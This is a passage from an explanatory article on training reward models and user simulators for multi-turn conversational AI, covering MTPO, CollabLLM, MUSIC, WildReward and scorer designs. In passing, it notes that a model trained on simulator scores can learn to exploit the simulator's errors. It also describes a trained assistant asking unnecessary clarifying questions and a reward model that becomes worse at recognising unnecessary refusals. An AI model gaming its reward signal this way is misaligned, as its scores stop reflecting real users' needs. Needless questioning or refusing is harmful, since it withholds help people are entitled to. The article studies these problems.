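This is the continuation score with a probability of winning in place of *R*. The rival conversation *c′* starts from the beginning instead of from *x*ₜ, so a reply has to do well against conversations that took a different course. Shani and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the procedure converges to a policy that no other policy beats on average, once the penalty is included. In a variant, MTPO-τ, the teacher competes against a blend of its current and initial versions. The researchers suspect that this helps because two conversations from the same confident policy are often too similar for it to learn much from comparing them.

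Gemini Ultra judged the trained teachers on 1,000 conversations each.

| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF preferred to single-turn-reward | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ preferred to single-turn-reward | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO-τ preferred to multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

The 95 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because the paper's result for the same comparison in the opposite direction implies 93 per cent. Multi-turn RLHF had a small advantage with the 770-million-parameter model and a large one with the 3-billion-parameter model. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the advantage would keep growing with larger models.

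The single-turn-value baseline appears only in a larger comparison judged by a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, and its result weakens the case for scoring continuations. Its feedback came from actual continuations, yet the judge preferred the resulting teacher to the one trained on Gemini's predictions in only 48.5 per cent of comparisons. The judge preferred multi-turn RLHF to both, in 59 and 60 per cent of comparisons. Shani and colleagues' explanation is that continuations show how well a reply works for the policy that produced them, and that this information goes out of date as training changes the policy. If each reply had only one continuation, chance could also have hidden much of the benefit.

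The same comparison gives a reason to doubt that one number can summarise a conversational model. The judge preferred the single-turn-reward teacher to the original model in 84 per cent of comparisons and the multi-turn RLHF teacher to the original in 79 per cent, but preferred the multi-turn RLHF teacher when the two teachers were compared with each other. A single Bradley-Terry score for each teacher cannot produce that pattern, but a preference model can because it compares conversations directly.

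Comparisons can still replace a numerical reward where one exists. In a second environment, a simulated dealer tries to sell a car for as much as possible. MTPO, trained only on which of two conversations had gone better, reached an average reward of 57.1, compared with 58.4 for a policy trained on the sale price.

The evidence comes from a narrow setting. The students were simulated, the T5 models were small even for 2024, and an LLM supplied all the preferences. Shani and colleagues say they aimed to match Gemini's preferences, not people's, and call the work a proof of concept. The results support training on whole conversations when an LLM's judgment of whole conversations is the standard, but the experiments don't test the claim about human raters that motivated the work.

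### Scoring a reply by its simulated future

Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM uses the continuation score and generates new continuations as the policy changes. This avoids the out-of-date values that Shani and colleagues blamed for their weak baseline. Wu and colleagues call their score the multiturn-aware reward. It assumes that the user has a goal *g*, which the scorer knows and the assistant has to discover. The conversation reward inside it has three parts:

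$$R(c \mid g) = \text{task success}(c, g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(c),\, 1) + \text{judge}(c)$$

Task success compares the final product of the conversation with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The middle term penalises length, because users have to read and write all the text. For code and maths, λ is 0.0005, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens loses half a point and one of 2,000 or more loses a full point. The last term is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the assistant is. The method needs no trained reward model, but it does need a reference, which the fern owner's conversation lacks.

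To sample continuations, Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini play the user. They give it the user's goal, such as the finished article the user wants, and instruct it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and put in little effort. For each candidate reply, they sample three continuations of up to two turns each between the simulated user and the assistant. The candidate with the higher average reward counts as better.

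One of their cases closely resembles the fern example. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. One assistant immediately writes code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, without checking whether the user wants this. Another first asks what the user wants. An LLM judge that rated each reply for helpfulness preferred the immediate code. Both replies scored zero on a test of task success, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question, because its continuations included a correct program.

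Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in several ways. The table shows the version that learned from new preference pairs generated during training, and the original model with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user in these tests too.

| Task and measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: word overlap with target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
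| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: programs that pass tests, % | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: correct answers, % | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues report relative gains over the best baseline of 18.5 per cent in task performance and 46.3 per cent in interactivity. On the 200 maths problems, accuracy rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent, or from 25 correct answers to 33. The rise in interactivity is larger but less surprising, because the training reward included an LLM judge's rating of the same quality, and the judge was told to give the top mark only to assistants that ask all the relevant questions. The trained model also wrote less, with maths conversations falling from 3,400 tokens to 2,370, so longer answers do not explain its higher scores.

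The most direct test of the continuation score is an experiment by Wu and colleagues on the document task. They trained one model on the full reward with no continuation and others on the same reward with continuations of one, two or three turns. The models trained with continuations did better on task performance, length and interactivity. Longer continuations generally helped, but two turns gave the best balance between benefit and compute.

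Training on this reward can also make a model ask too many questions. Wu and colleagues tested the coding version of CollabLLM on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, compared with 90 per cent for the original, so unnecessary questions nearly tripled. Users whose requests are mostly clear might prefer the original model.

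Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Participants exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, rated the interaction after every three and rated the document at the end. Documents written with CollabLLM averaged 8.5 out of 10, and 57 per cent of its users rated theirs 9 or above, compared with 39 per cent for the original model. Overall satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher. CollabLLM users also finished 10.4 per cent sooner than users of the original model and 15.6 per cent sooner than users of the prompted one. The prompted model annoyed some participants by repeatedly asking the same questions. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while CollabLLM's rose. One CollabLLM user still complained of having to repeat information, so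 rewarding good continuations did not eliminate the kind of memory fault that spoiled the neighbour's note.

### How much depends on the simulated user

CollabLLM's gains with real people suggest that a prompted LLM can simulate users well enough for training, but later tests make this less certain. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users. They kept everything else the same, including the LLM judges, which gave each finished conversation one score. One simulator was an LLM prompted to play a user. Another was the same LLM fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

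They then ran a study with 283 people that largely followed Wu and colleagues' protocol. Participants chose the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator over the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, which is not a detectable improvement. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time, and over the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3 per cent of the time.

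The judges' scores had given little warning of this. The table shows average scores out of 100 when each assistant talked to different simulators.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other real conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

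A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have seen a gain of 20 points and no difference between the two trained assistants. Suh and colleagues recommend testing with a simulator not used in training, and doing so here does show the difference. It would not have shown that people saw no improvement in the assistant trained with role-play, because that assistant gained 12 points even with the fine-tuned simulators. The human study covered only writing tasks, which may explain part of the mismatch.

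On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, assistants trained with role-playing simulators did better when the simulated users began with a real opening message or had a described personality, but they still did worse than the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model significantly improved results for the fine-tuned simulator but not for the role-playing one. The simulator mattered most for creative writing and editing, and made no significant difference in maths and coding, where success depends more on finding the right answer than on understanding the user.

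These results don't refute CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues used a different simulator with a more detailed prompt, a larger assistant and a reward that included a reference solution. They also scored each reply by its continuations instead of giving the conversation one score. Their participants rated an interaction they had experienced, while Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn, before they knew what either would lead to, and continued from the one they preferred. Choosing this early puts a useful clarifying question at the same disadvantage as in the fern example, so an assistant that had learned to ask good questions might do worse in this design than in Wu and colleagues'.

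*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones in more detail. In the study, 451 people and 31 LLM simulators played the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, served by the same AI agent. People sent short messages 29 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, and people were polite in 15 per cent of theirs. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates before being asked. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

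These habits could bias a comparison between an immediate answer and a clarifying question in either direction. A simulator that volunteers every detail leaves little to ask about, so an immediate answer looks better than it should. One that answers every question overrates asking, because real users may ignore questions or leave. If a conversation in the fern example scores 0.1 whenever the user gives up after the question, asking scores no better than answering immediately once 43 per cent of users give up.

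Fine-tuning on real conversations doesn't always produce a better simulator. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of resemblance to people into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of real participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8B, whose training recipe Suh and colleagues followed for their successful simulator, scored only 62.0. Zhou and colleagues think that such models have trouble following the tasks' complicated instructions. In casual conversation a simulator mainly has to sound like a user, but in these tasks it also has to remember a booking and pursue a particular request. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote one simulator's prompt in light of their findings, which made some of its habits more human but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

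Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, concluding in *SimulatorArena* that user simulators can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluating multi-turn conversations. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of that work, simulators agreed better with human evaluations when given a profile of the user. The optimistic conclusion is compatible with the other findings, since a simulator can rank assistants correctly while making all of them look too good. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better may therefore need a less realistic simulator than one who trains on the scores, because a model can learn to exploit the simulator's errors during training.

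Researchers are also beginning to use the simulator as the scorer. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), this gave a somewhat better training signal and removed the calls to external judges. Computing the continuation score this way would take less compute, but the model's errors would then affect both the simulated user's messages and the ratings. Zhou and colleagues found that LLMs rated conversations more generously than people did on most aspects of the experience. GPT-5.1, for example, gave much higher ratings than the human participants for willingness to use the agent again.

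Developers can depend less on the simulator by starting from real conversations and simulating only the next few turns, as Suh and colleagues suggest. They can also use the continuation score only where one candidate reply answers the user and another asks a question, and score the latest reply elsewhere. To check the result, Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard cases. At the $10 per conversation that Wu and colleagues paid participants, about 200 conversations would cost $2,000 before fees, compared with the $170,000 estimated earlier for having people score a single training run.

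## Collecting conversation pairs to train on

A reward model learns to judge whole conversations by comparing good ones with worse ones, but public datasets contain few such comparisons. According to *MUSIC*, which proposes a way to generate them, widely used datasets consist mostly of single questions with two replies each, or longer conversations whose two versions differ only in the last reply.

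Some conversations in *HelpSteer3-Preference* have several turns. The researchers replaced the earlier assistant replies in these conversations with newly generated ones, which annotators read but did not rate. The annotators then compared two candidates for the last reply. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most closely.

### What a difference in the last reply can teach

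Because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only score differences, whatever the two conversations share can drop out. Let *h* be the shared history and *a* and *b* the two last replies, and split the score into a part *g* for the history and a part *d* for the last reply:

$$r(h,a) - r(h,b) = \big[g(h) + d(h,a)\big] - \big[g(h) + d(h,b)\big] = d(h,a) - d(h,b)$$

This pair does not directly train *g*, the part of the score that should reflect how well the conversation went before the last reply.

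Pairs that differ only in the last reply can still train the reward model to use earlier turns. If one version of the fern conversation ends with the correct note for the neighbour and the other with the faulty one, the model has to use the first reply to tell which note is correct. But these pairs can't show how much an early mistake should count, because both versions contain it. If the assistant gives bad watering advice in the first turn and a correct note in the third, the reward model may still lower the conversation's score because it has learned to recognise bad advice in last replies, but the loss doesn't require it to.

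Graf and colleagues found an easy way to give existing preference pairs a longer history. They place related user messages before the prompt, as in their benchmark. Some are paraphrases of the prompt, as if the user had been unhappy with the first answer, and others are questions on the same subject. GPT-4.1 writes each message independently, so no user simulator has to follow the conversation. The original prompt stays at the end, so any existing preference pair can still be used.

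To make new pairs, Graf and colleagues took the chosen reply from a strong model, such as GPT-4.1, and the rejected one from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. Adding 10,000 of these conversations raised Olmo 3 7B's win rate against its own single-turn replies from 35.0 to 41.2 per cent. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose only from 37.4 to 39.1 per cent, but reached 43.4 per cent when they added 20,000 conversations, some of them written by models talking to themselves. Last-turn pairs can therefore improve a policy's last replies, but the experiment didn't test whether they also train a reward model to account for earlier ones.

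### Generating pairs that differ in several turns

The researchers behind *MUSIC*, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, generate both conversations of a pair and make one of them worse at every new turn:

1. Take a conversation from an existing dataset and keep a random number of turns from its beginning. Both versions start with these turns.
2. Have a user simulator read each version so far and write the next user message.
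3. In the chosen version, have an assistant simulator answer that message normally.
4. In the rejected version, have the assistant simulator invent a different but closely related request and write a good answer to it that does not answer the user. Add only the answer to the conversation and discard the invented request.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to five turns and save the two conversations as a preference pair.

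For example, both conversations might begin with the fern owner's first question and the advice to water every three days. The simulated user then asks which fertiliser to use. In the chosen version, the assistant recommends a half-strength liquid feed. In the rejected version, it secretly changes the request to how to repot a Boston fern and answers that question well.

The histories now differ, so the simulated user writes a different message in each. In the chosen version, she asks who should water the plant while she is away, and the assistant suggests a neighbour who can come every three days. In the rejected version, she asks about fertiliser again. The assistant changes her question to which fertiliser helps orchids flower, and recommends an orchid feed. The rejected conversation now has two faulty turns, because both replies are fluent and about houseplants but neither helps her.

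Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model, wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns. The researchers took the beginnings of the conversations from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a common training set for reward models, and used only conversations of up to five turns. After removing everything longer than 2,048 tokens, they had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 synthetic ones. They trained two reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. They trained the baseline on the original pairs and the augmented model on all 104,000.

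The first test used the reward models for best-of-N selection, generating N candidate replies and keeping the one with the highest score. Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated a user who opened with one of 1,000 prompts from two public collections, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct served as the assistant. At each of three turns, the assistant generated two, four or eight candidates, and the conversation continued from the highest-scoring one. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared pairs of finished conversations in both orders. It chose those guided by the augmented model more often, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates. Selecting replies with either reward model clearly beat generating only one reply per turn.

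The second test checked whether training on the synthetic conversations had made the reward model worse at judging single replies. It used RewardBench, a standard benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score.

| RewardBench category | Original pairs, % | With synthetic pairs, % |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| Difficult chat | 83.8 | 85.1 |
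| Safety | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| Reasoning | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| Overall | 85.7 | 87.2 |

The largest gain was in reasoning, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that logically structured conversations help a reward model assess the steps of an argument.

### Whether the extra turns made the difference

The results show that the synthetic pairs were useful, but not that spreading their faults over several turns made them so. A fair control would have added 31,000 synthetic pairs with the same kind of fault in the last reply only.

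The two reward models also made different numbers of passes through their data. Each trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, or 160,000 pairs in all, which came to 2.2 passes for the baseline and 1.5 for the augmented model. The researchers recommend fewer than two passes to avoid overfitting, so the baseline may have been at a disadvantage.

Best-of-N selection also tests only whether the reward model can pick the best next reply, because the candidates at each turn share a history. The synthetic pairs were meant to teach the model to compare two different conversations, which best-of-N selection never requires.

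Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training conversations, played the user in the test and judged the result. No person rated the conversations. Because Gemini wrote both conversations in every synthetic pair, the reward model can't have learned from those pairs simply to prefer Gemini's style. But it could have learned Gemini's standard for a relevant answer, which Gemini would then reward as the judge.

The choice of fault may matter most to someone building a scorer. *MUSIC* mentions inconsistency and ignored constraints as ways to make a rejected reply worse, but its prompt asks only for a reply that answers the wrong question. A reward model can detect that fault by comparing each reply with the message just before it. The neighbour's note answers the right question but fails because of something the assistant said two turns earlier. Slow drift, where each reply strays slightly further from the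 user's purpose, is a third kind of fault. A developer could plant all of these in training pairs, as the PRMB benchmark does for testing.

The simulated user's messages may even reveal which conversation is worse. A user who receives an irrelevant reply is likely to repeat the question or complain, and a reward model could learn to base its scores on complaints instead of the quality of the replies.

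The researchers acknowledge that the LLMs they used for simulation and judging may miss or distort human preferences, and they suggest adding human judgments. They also note the limits of using short conversations and a fairly small model, but they don't discuss the narrow choice of fault or the missing control.

### Do people agree with the intended label?

A simulator told to write a worse conversation may fail to do so, or people may not mind the difference. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) measured how often this happens with customer-service agents, LLMs that talk to a customer and can change a booking or an account. They instructed the agents to perform badly, adequately or well on friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem. They then paired attempts at the same task that had different instructions, and six people, in two groups of three, judged 150 pairs.

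The intended label matched the majority's choice in 73.3 per cent of pairs. Chang and colleagues then had two LLM judges read each pair and discarded it if either disagreed with the label. Agreement with people rose to 84.6 per cent in the 104 remaining pairs. Nearly all of this increase came from the first judge's filtering, which removed 36 pairs. People had agreed with the label in only 14 of those. The second judge removed ten more, including eight where people had agreed with the label.

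The effect on training follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If a fraction *q* of labels for a certain kind of pair is correct, the loss is lowest when the score difference is:

$$r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With *q* = 0.733 the difference is 1.0, and with *q* = 0.846 it is 1.7. Random errors shrink the gap between good and bad conversations without reversing it. Systematic errors are worse because they can reverse it. If customers with urgent problems prefer curt replies but the warmer reply is labeled better in every pair, the reward model learns the wrong preference for those customers.

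The labels in *MUSIC* may be more accurate than 73 per cent, because answering the wrong question is a more obvious fault than sounding neutral instead of warm. But the researchers filtered only for length and didn't check the labels against human judgments. Filtering for more than length needn't cost much, since Chang and colleagues spent $23.63 on models to generate and filter 1,000 usable pairs. At that rate, 31,000 pairs would cost about $730.

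### Paying people to compare whole conversations

People can supply pairs that differ in every turn without any planted faults. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once, which kept the conversations comparable. After at least three turns, and typically six, participants chose a winner or declared a tie, overall and on each of four qualities.

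The shared messages probably put clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because the user can't answer one assistant's question without sending the other a message that doesn't fit its conversation.

Participants earned £9 an hour and took about 15 minutes per comparison, or £2.25 each. At that rate, collecting as many comparisons as *MUSIC* has synthetic pairs would cost about £70,000 before fees. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants through its platform.

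Participants declared a tie in 10 per cent of overall comparisons but in 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety. A comparison with a winner therefore costs £2.50 for the former and £6.40 for the latter. Ties are still usable, because Petrova and colleagues use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that gives ties their own probability. Ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences in safety, so the researchers recommend specially designed situations for that.

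The participants' ages also affect what a reward model would learn. A model's rank in a single age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. A reward model trained mainly on young people's preferences would score the Mistral model too highly for older users.

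Conversations about freely chosen topics contain few serious failures. GPT-4.1 afterwards rated 92.6 per cent of the conversations as having achieved the user's purpose. Such data can show which of two competent assistants people prefer, but a developer who wants to train a scorer to recognise forgotten instructions would have to buy many conversations to find enough examples.

Judging existing replies is quicker, although the difficulty of the material makes a large difference.

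| Task | Average or typical time |
|---|---|
| Judging helpfulness or harmlessness | just under 1 minute |
| Ranking two long replies to a difficult question | 7 minutes |
| Ranking the same replies and marking good and bad passages | 7.6 minutes |
| Holding and comparing two conversations | 15 minutes |

The first timing comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), where also asking people to explain their reasoning aloud raised the total to about six minutes. The next two come from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Marking passages added only 9 per cent to the time because people had to read both replies closely anyway. Each disliked passage could then yield another preference pair, for an average of 10.4 pairs per task instead of one. The same method could show which turn of a conversation went wrong.

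For *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), models wrote branching conversations with text and images, and people then rated each turn on four qualities and each whole conversation on five. The raters produced 32,459 sets of judgments without having to hold the conversations themselves.

LLM judges agreed with people about 60 per cent of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. Chen and colleagues conclude that LLMs should not yet replace human annotators for this work. They also found that reward models learned turn-level preferences more easily than conversation-level ones. Replacing last-turn pairs with whole-conversation pairs may therefore make the data more complete but harder to learn from. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the task involves images, unlike ordinary chat, so the gap between turn-level and conversation-level results may differ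 for newer models or ordinary chat.

### Using what users write next

Companies that run chatbots already have a record of how users react to replies. A user who writes "I asked for Python, not C++" gives the company a free judgment of the previous reply, based on an instruction from earlier in the conversation that a hired rater might overlook.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such reactions in WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Suh and colleagues used to train a user simulator. They first had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify 10,000 user messages that followed a reply. About 82 per cent carried no feedback, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent positive. Peng and colleagues read 200 of the messages themselves and found that about 86 per cent of those without feedback were new, unrelated requests.

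To turn these messages into training data, they first removed conversations in languages other than English and Chinese, requests that needed images or outside tools, histories of more than 20 turns, and very short messages. The LLM then sorted the user's reaction into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral reaction, interested engagement, and clear satisfaction. It was supposed to choose neutral when the evidence was weak.

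Peng and colleagues then changed some of the labels in two ways. First, they relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one from the same user within two turns. This added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29 per cent, though they had checked the idea on only 20 examples, of which 90 per cent supported it. Second, they corrected 572 labels where users had complained because the assistant rightly refused a dangerous request. They then discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples.

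Some of these labels come from the LLM rather than from users, because its instructions allow it to assess the reply itself when the user's message is unclear, marking a good reply as positive and a poor one as negative. An increase of 12,310 positive examples, or 29 per cent, implies a total of about 55,000, or three in ten of all examples. In the original sample, only one in 18 reactions with any feedback was positive. The broader category of interested engagement probably accounts for part of this rise, but the LLM's own assessments could also account for some of it.

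Each example has one reply and a label *y* from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction), so there are no pairs for the Bradley-Terry model. Peng and colleagues instead trained the reward model to estimate the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is the expected label:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. If the true label is 3, the correct answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no, so the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, or 0.72. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

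Every label refers to the same scale, so scores for different conversations can be compared, which Bradley-Terry scores don't guarantee. On 948 examples held out of training, Peng and colleagues' model separated accepted from rejected replies better than several conventional reward models did. Two of the researchers had checked the test labels, but these came from largely the same procedure as the training labels, which gave the model an advantage.

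On public benchmarks, the larger of their two models, with eight billion parameters, had mixed results against eight conventional reward models.

| Benchmark | WildReward, 8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
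| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

The model did best where it had to ignore length and style or choose a factually correct reply. Peng and colleagues attribute this to real users complaining about long answers that turn out to be wrong. But the model was not the best at predicting human preferences, even though it had learned from people's reactions.

The 572 corrected labels make up only 0.3 per cent of the data but had a large effect. Without them, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent on requests that an assistant should refuse, and rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent on harmless requests that it should answer. The corrections made the reward model much better at recognising justified refusals but worse at recognising unnecessary ones. A developer who uses complaints as labels therefore has to examine refusals separately.

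Peng and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of data, the reward model did better when ten times as many people had contributed. In a final experiment, they used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy generated eight replies to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a preference pair for DPO. The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the replies. All six benchmarks use single prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy improved at long conversations.

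WildReward doesn't fix the defect in last-turn data either, since each label covers one reply, not the whole conversation. The last reply in a conversation gets no reaction. The fern owner would probably thank the assistant for its friendly note and discover the mistake two weeks later, with no reason to return to the conversation.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) is more doubtful about such data, and its full title calls the feedback "noisy as a learning signal". The paper uses the content of a complaint as well as its tone. If a user asks for more detail, a model writes a more detailed reply to the original message. A developer could pair this reply with the one that drew the complaint, although the two conversations would again differ in only one reply.

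Clicks are more plentiful than comments but harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied reply as one that the user liked and then chose to copy. Suppose 60 per cent of users like a piece of code and half of them copy it, while 80 per cent like a joke and a tenth of them copy it. The code is then copied by 30 per cent of users and the joke by 8 per cent, so the code looks better although more people liked the joke. A developer who counts every uncopied reply as a failure will train the scorer to prefer replies that people tend to copy.

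A company that only wants a better policy can skip the reward model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train the policy directly on users' follow-up messages. Messages unrelated to the model's reply have almost no effect on the training.

### Which source suits which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable source | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next reply in a conversation | Human comparisons of last replies with a long history | Whether some rejected replies contradict earlier turns |
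| Scoring finished conversations at low cost | Synthetic pairs with faults in several turns | Whether people agree with the labels |
| Detecting a particular fault | Synthetic pairs with that fault planted in otherwise good conversations | Whether the scorer also finds natural examples |
| Learning what a group of users prefers | Whole-conversation comparisons by members of that group | Ties, ages and how often the assistants fail |
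| Learning what annoys users of an existing product | Their follow-up messages | Refusals, and labels that rest on the LLM's opinion |

Most developers will need more than one source. For a scorer that has to catch the neighbour's note, they could start with existing last-turn pairs and add conversations in which a model has rewritten one reply to contradict an earlier one. The contradiction should sometimes come in the second turn and sometimes in the tenth, and the simulated user shouldn't always notice it. Several LLM judges could remove doubtful labels before training. Human comparisons are too expensive to make up most of the data, but 500 would cost about £1,100 at Petrova and colleagues' rate. Developers could keep these out of training and use them to test the finished scorer.

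## Choosing and training the scorer

After collecting suitable pairs, a developer has to decide what kind of model to train on them. The simplest design returns only a number. Others write out a judgment first, learn from the verdicts of several LLM judges, or add an analysis to an existing judge. The compute a scorer needs depends mostly on how much text it writes, because a language model can read a whole conversation in one pass but needs another pass for every token it generates.

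| Design | Input | Output | Training objective | Cost per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a linear layer | One conversation | A number | Score the chosen conversation above the rejected one (Bradley-Terry loss) | One pass |
| Generative reward model | One conversation, sometimes with a reference reply | Written judgments that a program converts to a number | Reproduce correct judgments token by token, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning | One pass, plus one for each token written |
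| Model trained on several judges' verdicts | One conversation | A number | Make the judges' choices as probable as possible, allowing for their errors | One pass, after a single payment for the judges' labels |
| Analysis added to an existing judge | One conversation with two candidate last replies | The better reply | None | Two or more calls to a large LLM, each producing a written analysis |

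### A language model that returns one number

To score the fern conversation, a program first joins its messages into a single text, with a marker before each message to identify the speaker. The model splits this text into tokens and computes a hidden state for each one, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Because the model reads from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole conversation, so the score comes from there. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge cultural propriety, gives the formula:

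$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the latest reply, and **h** is the last token's hidden state. The linear layer has a weight in **w** for each number in **h**, plus a constant *b* that does not affect the Bradley-Terry loss.

Programs usually process several conversations at once and pad the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. A score read from the padding would be unreliable, so *CRISP* reads it from the last token before the padding. The speaker markers also have to be the same in training and in use, because a missing final marker would change which token the score comes from.

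*CRISP* trains the linear layer and the rest of the model together. It goes through the data twice, adjusting the model after every 32 pairs. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, is 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the one with 4 billion. *MUSIC* uses 2 × 10⁻⁶ for its model with 9 billion parameters.

All these models accept at most 2,048 tokens. That is about five turns if the user and the assistant both average 197 tokens per message, as Claude 2 did in *BotChat*. Because of this limit, *MUSIC* tested conversations of only three turns. Training a scorer on such short texts leaves out the long conversations that take people the most time to judge.

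Cutting long conversations to fit can remove turns the scorer needs. If the program removes the beginning of the fern conversation, the watering advice disappears and the neighbour's note looks faultless. If it removes the end, the note itself is missing. Keeping the first and last turns would work for this example, but not for one where the crucial fact comes in the middle. A higher token limit is safer but takes more memory and computation. One model described below accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for about 20 turns of the same length.

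### Models that write before they score

A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, which a program turns into a score. Unlike a single number, the text can show the developer what was wrong with a conversation. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a model, called UnifiReward, for emotional support conversations.

Before each reply, the policy writes three reasoning steps. It analyses the conversation so far, infers the user's emotional state from their words and sometimes a photograph of their face, and chooses a strategy for supporting them. UnifiReward marks each step "True" or "False", then compares the reply with a reference reply and decides whether one is better, both are acceptable or neither is. It makes all these judgements in one sequence, so its verdict on the reply can depend on the steps. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid giving high marks to both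 the reasoning and the reply when the reasoning calls for comfort but the reply offers practical advice.

Twenty trained annotators supplied 21,868 labels for 5,467 dialogues. UnifiReward, an eight-billion-parameter model, learns to predict the text of the correct verdict:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} \log P(v_j \mid H, v_1, \ldots, v_{j-1})$$

Here, *H* is the material to be judged and *v*ⱼ is the *j*-th token of the verdict. If the verdict is one token long and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

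During policy training, each correct step earns 0.5 points, a reply at least as good as the reference earns 0.5, and an output with all its parts earns 1. A complete output with correct reasoning but a worse reply than the reference still earns 2.5 of the 3 points, even though the reply is the part meant for the user.

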